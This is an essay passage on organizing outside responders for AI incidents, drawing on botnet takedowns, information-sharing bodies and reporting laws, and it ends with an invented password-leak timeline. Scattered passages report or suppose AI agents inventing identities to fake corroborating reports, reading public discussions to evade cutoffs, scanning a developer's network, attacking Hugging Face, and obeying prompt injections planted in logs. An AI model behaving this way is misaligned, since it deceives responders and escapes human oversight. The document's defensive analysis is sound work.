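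The plan had a precedent. In 2012 Microsoft had taken over the domain of a Chinese provider, 3322.org, and blocked the known malicious names while other users carried on as usual, according to CircleID's *Nitol and 3322.org Takedown by Microsoft* (2012). In the No-IP case, Microsoft should have tested whether its servers could handle the load, perhaps by starting with one domain instead of 23.

Microsoft had also given No-IP no warning. After an earlier operation, Microsoft lawyer Richard Boscovich told Krebs on Security (2012) that the company asked courts to act without notifying the other side because the harm was immediate, and that it involved few people because people make mistakes. Secrecy makes sense if the provider is working with the criminals. But Techdirt's *After Microsoft Returns All Of No-IP's Seized Domains And Settles Lawsuit* quotes a settlement statement in which Microsoft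 accepted that No-IP's owner had not knowingly been involved. A phone call to No-IP might have got the malicious names closed without disconnecting anyone else.

A stop that looks easy to reverse can still last for days. Returning the domains did not bring everyone back online at once. *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown* (Lemos, 2014) reports that the last users got back online after nearly a week.

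Defenders can also disrupt each other's work. In June 2013, Microsoft and the FBI seized about 4,000 domains used by Citadel, malware that stole banking passwords. A Swiss researcher had already turned more than 300 of them into sinkholes, and he estimated that researchers held nearly 1,000 of the seized domains. Computerworld New Zealand's *Oops. Microsoft takes down some researchers' servers along with Citadel botnet sites* reports that several other sinkhole operators confirmed similar losses.

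The Swiss researcher had been sending data to the Shadowserver Foundation, which warned the owners of networks with infected machines. The seizure did the criminals no extra harm in up to a quarter of cases, and it stopped Shadowserver from warning victims of infections it had learned about through those domains.

Silicon UK's *Microsoft Angers Security Researchers With Boisterous Botnet Bust* reports that the researcher had even set up a registry where anyone could check which domains were already sinkholes. Microsoft seized those domains anyway. The company replied that it remained committed to working with researchers, but did not explain why it hadn't used the registry.

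A voluntary list helps only if people consult it. According to Shadowserver, the court order Microsoft obtained against the Necurs botnet in 2020 excluded domains belonging to legitimate researchers. That is a better safeguard, but somebody has to check who counts as a researcher, or criminals could claim the same exemption. The list also needs protecting, because criminals could use it to identify which domains are traps.

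Whoever can order an AI system stopped during an incident has to decide how sure to be that a report is right before acting on it. Let *p* be the probability that the report is right, *H* the harm that stopping the system would prevent if it is right, and *C* the harm from stopping the system if the report is wrong. Stopping is worthwhile if *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently if *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*).

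If wrongly stopping a hospital's system would do ten times as much harm as letting it misbehave a little longer, the responder should be at least 91% sure that it is misbehaving. For an agent on a rented machine that nobody else uses, wrongly stopping it might do only a tenth as much harm as letting it continue, and 9% would be enough. A narrower step requires less certainty. If taking away the hospital agent's ability to change records prevented the same harm as stopping the system, but did a tenth as much harm when done wrongly, 50% would be enough.

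Attackers would aim false reports at the systems whose loss would do the most damage, so a responder should be more suspicious of an anonymous report about a hospital's AI system than of the same report about a hobbyist's agent.

### Broken confidences and impostors

Responders exchange much of the information about a live attack in trust groups, which are private and vetted. Members share more there than they would in public because they expect others to respect the conditions they set.

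In 2012 Microsoft went to court against dozens of botnets built with the Zeus malware and published information about the people it believed were behind them. Several researchers told Krebs on Security that some of that information came from data they had shared in confidence. Michael Sandee of the Dutch security firm Fox-IT said the operation had compromised large international investigations, and predicted that people would stop sharing data or would share less useful data. Microsoft's Boscovich replied that contributors had told the company the information was either their own or free to use for this purpose, and that it could not have known about secret investigations.

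Both sides could have been telling the truth if somebody had passed the data on without the conditions on its use. Attaching those conditions to each item, including whether the recipient may act on it, would reduce that risk. Dark Reading's *Controversy Erupts Over Microsoft's Recent Takedown Of A Zeus Botnet* describes a broader check that the Honeynet Project proposed, a code of conduct under which researchers would weigh a takedown's benefits and risks beforehand and ask whether it would jeopardize a police investigation. This would delay a takedown only briefly if investigators were willing to answer, but they may be unable to admit that a case exists.

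A well-known group also makes impostors more believable. The HackerOne employee posed as an independent researcher, and an attacker could similarly get a victim's logs or explain away an intrusion by claiming to be a responder.

AI agents could do this too. An agent that invented identities, as one did in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, could send an incident group several reports that seemed to confirm each other but were no better evidence than one. It could also have its invented members vouch for one another.

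Identity checks like those for trusted access would make it harder to create fake members, but they wouldn't help if an agent stole a real member's login. If a member makes an unusual request, such as to stop a hospital's system, somebody should call the member back on a number the group already has.

Agents can learn from a group's public discussions without joining it. An agent could read a list of the accounts that volunteers had traced and stop using those accounts. Publishing the exact hour several companies plan to cut the agents off would be especially damaging.

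Keeping everything private also has a drawback, since published data helped volunteers find more of the sites the wiki agents had used. While agents are still running, it makes more sense to keep the details in a private channel and publish them when the run ends, but a volunteer who has information the investigation needs may not hear about the case until then.

Responders often ask an AI model to read logs collected as evidence, and an attacker may have planted a prompt injection in them. The injection can make the model's summary misleading, and it could do real damage if the model can also send email or revoke passwords. Responders should therefore keep those abilities away from any model that handles an attacker's text.

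### What the safeguards cost

Each safeguard slows responders down in a different way. The delays in this table are rough estimates.

| Safeguard | What it limits | What it misses | Cost in delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need-to-know sharing | How much one leak reveals | A leak by someone who does need the details | Hours or days if the person who could help isn't told |
| Several approvals | Forged reports and rash decisions | Approvers who all rely on the same bad evidence | Minutes with people on call, hours without |
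| Short-lived credentials | Use of stolen or forgotten access | An insider who can renew them | Minutes per renewal, more if the approver is asleep |
| Logged actions | How long misuse goes unnoticed | Misuse in logs nobody reads | Almost none for responders, but hours of work for reviewers |
| Reversible steps | Lasting damage from a mistake | Harm done while the system is off | Little on the day, but days of testing beforehand |

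A large group can still limit sensitive details to the members who need them. A hosting company, for example, can suspend an account without seeing the jailbreak that started the incident. If each person who sees the jailbreak has a 1% chance of leaking it, as assumed earlier, and only five people in a group of 100 see it, the chance of a leak is about 5%. The drawback is that the other 95 will occasionally miss something they would have recognized if they had seen the jailbreak.

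Suppose five people can authorize a stop, and each has an even chance of answering within 15 minutes at night. If one approval is enough, a genuine request is approved within 15 minutes in 97% of cases. Requiring two approvals cuts this to 81%, and three cuts it to 50%.

Suppose each of the five would accept a forged report 5% of the time, and the forger can wait for all of them to look at it. The forgery succeeds 23% of the time if one approval is enough, 2% if the rule requires two, and 0.1% if it requires three. Requiring a second approval therefore prevents most of the forgeries that would otherwise succeed and adds a fairly modest delay, while requiring a third adds a much longer delay for a small gain.

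This assumes that the approvers make their mistakes independently. If they all read the same forged logs, a second signature may add almost no protection. One approver should check something the reporter couldn't have supplied, for example by calling the system's operator. If the operator doesn't answer, the approvers must choose between waiting and acting on weaker evidence.

Short-lived credentials can expire in the middle of an investigation, for example when access lasts eight hours and a responder works through the night. A colleague could renew the access and log the renewal, but an attacker might then pose as a tired responder who urgently needs an extension. It is safer to renew access only for a session already open on a device the group knows.

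HackerOne's logs were of little use until a customer complained, by which time the employee had had access for 11 weeks. An automatic alert for anyone who opens far more reports than their colleagues do might catch a careless thief sooner, but it would probably miss a patient one whose job is to read reports all day.

Reversible steps can make up for some of the time that approvals take. One responder could have the power to freeze a single agent for an hour, with its memory and logs intact, while two others decide whether to keep it frozen. A forged report would then stop the target's agent for an hour. An online shop could tolerate that, but a hospital might not, so freezing an agent in a system like the hospital's should require a second person's approval from the start.

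## Ways to organize outside researchers for AI incidents

Someone has to run safeguards like these, choose the members and answer calls at any hour. There are at least five ways to organize this work. A clearinghouse receives reports of flaws and warns every developer affected. A trust group shares information privately during a live incident. An on-call roster lists vetted people who have agreed to help at short notice. An information-sharing body, run by an industry or a government, passes warnings among its members all year. An investigation board works out what went wrong after an incident.

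| Form | Who admits members | Information and powers | Who pays | Who is liable | Closest existing body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse | Its own staff | Sees unfixed flaws and sets publication dates, but can't force a fix | Government, donors or developers | The organization that runs it | CERT/CC |
| Trust group | Existing members | Sees live evidence; each member can use only the powers of their own job | Mostly nobody | Each member personally, unless the group forms a legal entity | Cryptolaemus |
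| On-call roster | Whoever runs it, after background checks | Sees what the victim shares and does what the victim authorizes | A government or subscribers | The volunteer, unless a law or contract says otherwise | Michigan Cyber Civilian Corps |
| Information-sharing body | Its board or a government agency | Sees members' warnings, but has no power over their systems | Members or taxpayers | Members, with some legal protection for sharing | Frontier Model Forum |
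| Investigation board | The government | Can demand evidence if a law allows it, but arrives too late to stop anything | Taxpayers | The government, within limits set by law | National Transportation Safety Board |

The Michigan corps sends vetted volunteers to help organizations in the state after a cyberattack, and a 2017 state law protects them from most lawsuits over that work. Volunteers on an AI roster would need similar protection, which would be harder to arrange because the victim, the developer and the volunteer might be in three different countries.

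US law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies one less reason to resist its investigations. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a weaker equivalent for cybersecurity that the US government set up in 2022, could not compel evidence. In January 2025 the government dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese break-ins at phone companies. A board for AI would probably need its own law to survive a change of administration.

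### Three groups that already do similar work

Shadowserver, the nonprofit that set up the Conficker mailing list, looks for infected and vulnerable machines across the internet and tells their owners. It runs sinkholes, scans for exposed machines, and sets up decoys that record attacks. Its chief executive, Piotr Kijewski, says in Help Net Security's *How the Shadowserver Foundation helps network defenders with free intelligence feeds* that a staff of 30 can do this only because they have automated most of the work.

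Any organization with a presence on the internet can subscribe to Shadowserver's reports for free. APNIC's *Securing your network using Shadowserver reports* (2021) explains that the applicant lists the network addresses it controls, Shadowserver verifies the list, and nobody signs a formal agreement. Shadowserver (2022) says it sends each network's data only to the network's owner and the relevant national response team. A dishonest subscriber can therefore leak only their own organization's weaknesses, which lets Shadowserver have more than 10,000 subscribers without the leak problem of a big mailing list.

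Money is a bigger problem. Shadowserver's *Alliance & Funding Drive* (2025) puts operating costs at $400,000 a month and says that fewer than 1% of the 9,000 organizations it then served gave any financial support. An equal split would be about $44 a month per organization, but charging might drive away the schools and small hospitals that most need the warnings. Partners who pay can influence what Shadowserver scans and sinkholes. That seems harmless when the partners are potential victims, but it would be more worrying if an AI group's partners were the developers whose agents it was watching.

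Volunteers at the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD) scan the internet for machines with known vulnerabilities, email the owners, and scan again later to see who has fixed the problem. They also warn people whose passwords turn up in leaked databases. Shadowserver helps police disrupt criminal networks, but DIVD's *Code of Conduct 2.1* says that the institute studies threats, not the people behind them, and doesn't serve the needs of governments or law enforcement.

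DIVD admits that it works "at the edges of what is legally allowed". It relies on three tests that Dutch courts have used: the work must meet a need of society, the means must be proportionate, and researchers must choose the least intrusive method that works. They may confirm a vulnerability but never patch it, because that is up to the owner. According to DIVD's *Frequently asked questions*, Dutch prosecutors and the national cybersecurity center endorse this approach. The institute screens all its volunteers and requires them to live in the Netherlands, for legal reasons. A British group that copied the method would have no such endorsement and could be breaking the Computer Misuse Act.

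Cryptolaemus, a white-hat group that fought the Emotet malware, began in June 2018, when a system administrator asked a Twitter group chat whether anyone wanted to form a working group on Emotet. Almost everyone said yes. *Meet the white-hat group fighting Emotet, the world's most dangerous malware*, a 2020 report by Cimpanu, describes how members tracked Emotet's servers, analyzed its code and published their findings every day so that administrators could block it. Some members worked for direct competitors. The group listed just over 20 members, but others stayed anonymous because their contracts didn't allow them to share this kind of information, which meant they took a personal legal risk that no organization had agreed to cover.

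Emotet's operators apparently read the posts too. Joseph Roosen, one of the researchers, said the operators had changed tactics within minutes of a post too often for it to be a coincidence. An AI agent that searched the web for traces of its own activity could react at least as fast.

Data from the Cryptolaemus group proved most useful when police moved against Emotet in January 2021. Each copy of the malware carried a list of up to 100 control servers and tried them until one answered. Police could seize only some of the servers, so the security firm Team Cymru asked large network operators to block the others. Infected machines would then keep trying servers until they reached one the police controlled. Team Cymru's *Taking Down Emotet* says the firm built the list of servers from its own data, Cryptolaemus's and one other source.

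Team Cymru had expected about 65% of the operators to help. Only one declined to join the calls, saying it would not act without legal papers, and one that did join couldn't make changes during a COVID-19 lockdown. On January 26 the number of working Emotet control servers fell from more than 100 to zero. The volunteers had no power over the servers, but they had spent two and a half years learning which ones mattered. Emotet came back ten months later, but the takedown is still a good model for an AI incident in which agents depend on many companies.

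### Clearinghouses for AI flaws

The Disclosure Coordination Center that Longpre and Appel propose would route each report to everyone who might need to act. Besides developers, that could include suppliers of training data, sites that host models, app makers that use them, and government agencies. The center would also set the date for making a sensitive flaw public and handle requests for more time. In April 2025 the team was discussing a pilot with partners, according to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025). FLARE-AI, a reporting tool that some of the same researchers released in 2026, now does part of this routing.

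Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse for jailbreaks that would check reporters' identities, grade each jailbreak on a common scale, and notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time. It would also help developers share fixes. After the embargo, it would pay the finder and publish figures for each model, including how long fixes took.

The first proposal is better suited to flaws that aren't attacks, such as dangerous medical advice, and it reaches more of the companies that might have to act. The second gives developers more reason to respond, because the statistics would show which ones are slow. But it would pay finders from a fund that developers supply, so a developer unhappy with its grades could threaten to leave. Contracts lasting several years and some money from other sources would help. Checking identities protects dangerous material but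 deters employees who want to report anonymously.

Neither proposal is really designed for a live incident. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse would take reports on released models, so it might not have accepted one about the unreleased model that attacked Hugging Face. A victim also may not know which model is involved. Either body could fix this by accepting reports of ongoing harm that don't name the model.

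### Sharing among developers and with government

Developers already have a private channel in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee that the forum's six member firms are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about flaws in their models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

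According to the Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 issue brief, recipients may use shared information only for listed safety and security purposes. These include strengthening incident response plans in advance, but not responding jointly to an incident in progress. In its progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Forum says members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, among other things, but gives no figures. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the extent of this sharing made public, which would be little burden to members. The Forum plans to try sharing with other AI companies first, so independent researchers may have to wait.

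In August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, an NVIDIA-led group of more than 120 organizations, made a broader proposal. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange that would take confidential reports of incidents and near misses, notify affected organizations and publish lessons for defenders. No single company could control its findings. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs expects the near-miss reports to be the most valuable part, because nobody publishes them now. One near miss occurred in June 2026, when OpenAI caught an agent scanning its network. If other developers had heard about it, they could have checked their own test environments that week.

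Many US industries have an information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for one on AI, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that three parts of the government were supposed to establish it together. Seven months later, a CISA official described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

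IT-ISAC, the ISAC for the information technology industry, had already suggested another route in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. It has a stake in this proposal, but existing centers do have the advantage that a bank or hospital hit by an AI agent may already belong to one and know whom to call.

The government has since announced more groups. In July 2026 it said it would bring AI developers and essential services together to share information on vulnerabilities (Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms, critical infrastructure and civil society. Geller (2026) noted in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA, the agency with the most experience of this kind of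 work, had no visible role in it.

Public funding can also disappear. State and local governments have had to take on more of their own cyber defense after changes in federal support for their information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026). The Center for Internet Security, the nonprofit that runs the ISAC, is now testing OpenAI's technology with its members. This may help them, but a warning service that relies on a developer's tools needs a way to work without them when that developer's model is misbehaving.

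Companies that share information also worry about lawsuits. A 2015 US law protects them when they exchange certain technical details of cyber threats. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) says the law will expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews it. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that the administration's approach to AI threats relies heavily on the voluntary cooperation this law makes possible. Even if renewed, the law may not cover a flaw that involves no cyberattack, such as a chatbot that encourages delusions.

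### What companies have to report

Some incident reporting is mandatory. The main rules for AI developers are in California, New York and the European Union. A separate US law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, covers organizations that an AI agent might attack. ExecutiveGov reported that the act's final regulations had not yet taken effect and that the administration had delayed them until May 2026.

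| Rule | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law | Developer, to the state | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York's frontier AI law | Developer, to the state | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Developer, to the European Commission | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious security breach, longer for other harm |
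| US critical infrastructure act | Infrastructure operator, to CISA | 72 hours, once the regulations apply |

These deadlines are too long for containment, though they suit a regulator that wants to know what has been going wrong. The reports also go to governments, not to other victims. Many incidents fall below the reporting thresholds. In California, a loss of control generally counts only if it causes death or injury, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The agents on the German wiki hurt nobody, so that incident would not meet the injury test.

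In its brief, the Forum argues against lowering the thresholds too far, because too many minor reports could hide the serious ones. It also warns that companies will share less if taking part in a voluntary forum can trigger a legal duty to report, and that short deadlines produce unreliable reports when the form requires people to state a cause they may not have found yet. An easy solution to this last problem is to ask for a short notice of what is happening now and an explanation later.

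In the Paris Call of November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the text sets no deadlines and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The promise could still be useful if the signatories agree on who receives alerts outside working hours and whether that person may pass them to a victim.

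### The case for leaving it to developers

According to the Forum's brief, the affected developer's own technical, legal and security teams primarily lead incident response, with lawyers, consultants and government agencies brought in as needed. This makes sense because the developer can usually shut the system down and has the customer list and the logs. Involving fewer people also helps prevent leaks. Developers are sometimes the first to notice an incident, as in an attack CNAS mentions that Anthropic caught through its own monitoring.

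But OpenAI had all these advantages in June 2026 and let its test continue. A developer also has something to lose by stopping its own product or experiment, and it cannot shut down open-weight models. The brief lists "affected parties" alongside internal teams as participants in a response, so even its account leaves some room for outsiders.

### The case for giving it to governments

*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) calls for an AI threat fusion center. Fusion centers are offices where several agencies combine what they know. Unlike volunteers or companies, a government can seize servers, demand records and ask foreign police for help. It can also protect people who act on its orders from lawsuits. The operator that turned down Team Cymru wanted that protection. Voters have at least some say over how a government uses these powers, but none over a trust group.

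But the police from the eight countries that took down Emotet could not reach much of its infrastructure. Team Cymru also notes that serving legal papers on a crooked hosting company could have warned the criminals. Governments can overreact, as the US government probably did with Claude Fable 5, and they may want to keep a flaw secret so they can use it for spying. The AI ISAC's slow start suggests that waiting for a government body before organizing anything else would be unwise.

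Developers should usually be the ones to stop their own models, and only governments should be able to force somebody to act. Outsiders don't need either power for much of what they do well, which includes noticing odd behavior, connecting reports from different victims and finding the right person to call.

### An invented incident, hour by hour

Suppose a company sells an office agent to 4,000 firms. The agents run on the customers' machines and use a model on the developer's servers. Late one Friday, an update leads many agents to save their working notes on a public paste site, where later sessions can look them up. No attacker is involved, but the notes expose about 1,000 passwords an hour.

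The first ones appear at 1 a.m. on Saturday. The developer sees normal traffic, and the two people who run the paste site are asleep.

At 3 a.m., a volunteer who searches websites for leaked passwords finds about 2,000, all in notes with the same odd layout. The volunteer can see the names of some firms but not which product wrote the notes. Testing a password would be a crime in many countries, but the volunteer is free to tell the firms and emails a few of them. Hardly anyone reads a security mailbox at that hour.

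The volunteer also files a report with a clearinghouse. If its staff work office hours, they will read it at 9 a.m. on Monday, when the site will hold about 56,000 passwords. Even if somebody is on duty, they won't know which developer to call. They could alert every developer at once, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest, but only after removing the passwords and the site's address. Otherwise the alert would show several companies how to get into thousands of others.

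At 3:30 the volunteer posts one note, with the names and passwords blacked out, in a trust group of 100 people. Half an hour later, a member recognizes the layout from an agent used at work. This is the group's great strength, since no form or database would have found the match as quickly. But the member may be breaking a confidentiality agreement, and anyone in the group could now find the rest of the notes by searching for the same layout.

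Two people from an on-call roster take over at 4:15. They install the product on their own machine, give it a made-up password and ask it to do ordinary office work. Twenty minutes later the password appears on the paste site. This is good evidence that the product is responsible, and they got it without touching any customer's data. Because the roster had asked for the developer's emergency number in advance, they can call it at 5 a.m. instead of going through a customer support chatbot.

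The developer has a 30-minute rule like OpenAI's and pauses the agents at 5:30, after about 4,500 passwords have leaked. Going back to last week's version would disrupt customers less than pausing the agents, but the developer first has to check that that version doesn't leak passwords too.

The passwords were still public, and only the paste site could hide them. The responders had reached one of its owners at 4:45. The owner hid the notes from the public but let the agents keep posting. Blocking the agents might have led them to move to another site that nobody was watching. Much like a sinkhole, this approach kept the passwords from thieves and produced a list of victims, on a system that the owner was entitled to change.

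By 7 a.m. the main job is to warn the firms. The developer can email all 4,000, but some will think the message is a scam. An ISAC can reach security staff who know and trust it. The safest method is Shadowserver's, which sends each firm only its own passwords. Sending every firm the full list would be quicker but much more dangerous. If the 2015 law has expired, lawyers may delay some of these messages for hours. The Frontier Model Forum could ask its members to check whether their own agents do the same thing, but that request wouldn't reach a smaller developer with the same fault.

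At noon the developer and the responders publish a warning. They name the product and tell customers to replace every password the agent could see, but leave out the site's name in case somebody else has kept copies of its pages.

None of the legal deadlines has passed by then. Even a 72-hour limit counted from the first leak would run until 1 a.m. on Tuesday. On Saturday, an investigation board would only need the developer to save its logs before repairing anything. Months later, the board could ask why testing had missed the fault and whether an employee had raised it before the release. The volunteers could ask too, but the developer wouldn't have to answer them.

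If each firm had been running the agent on its own copy of an open-weight model, nobody reached by phone at 5 a.m. could have stopped all of the agents. The paste site could still have hidden the notes, but each firm would then have had to switch off its own agent, and the length of the leak would have depended on how quickly the firms were warned.
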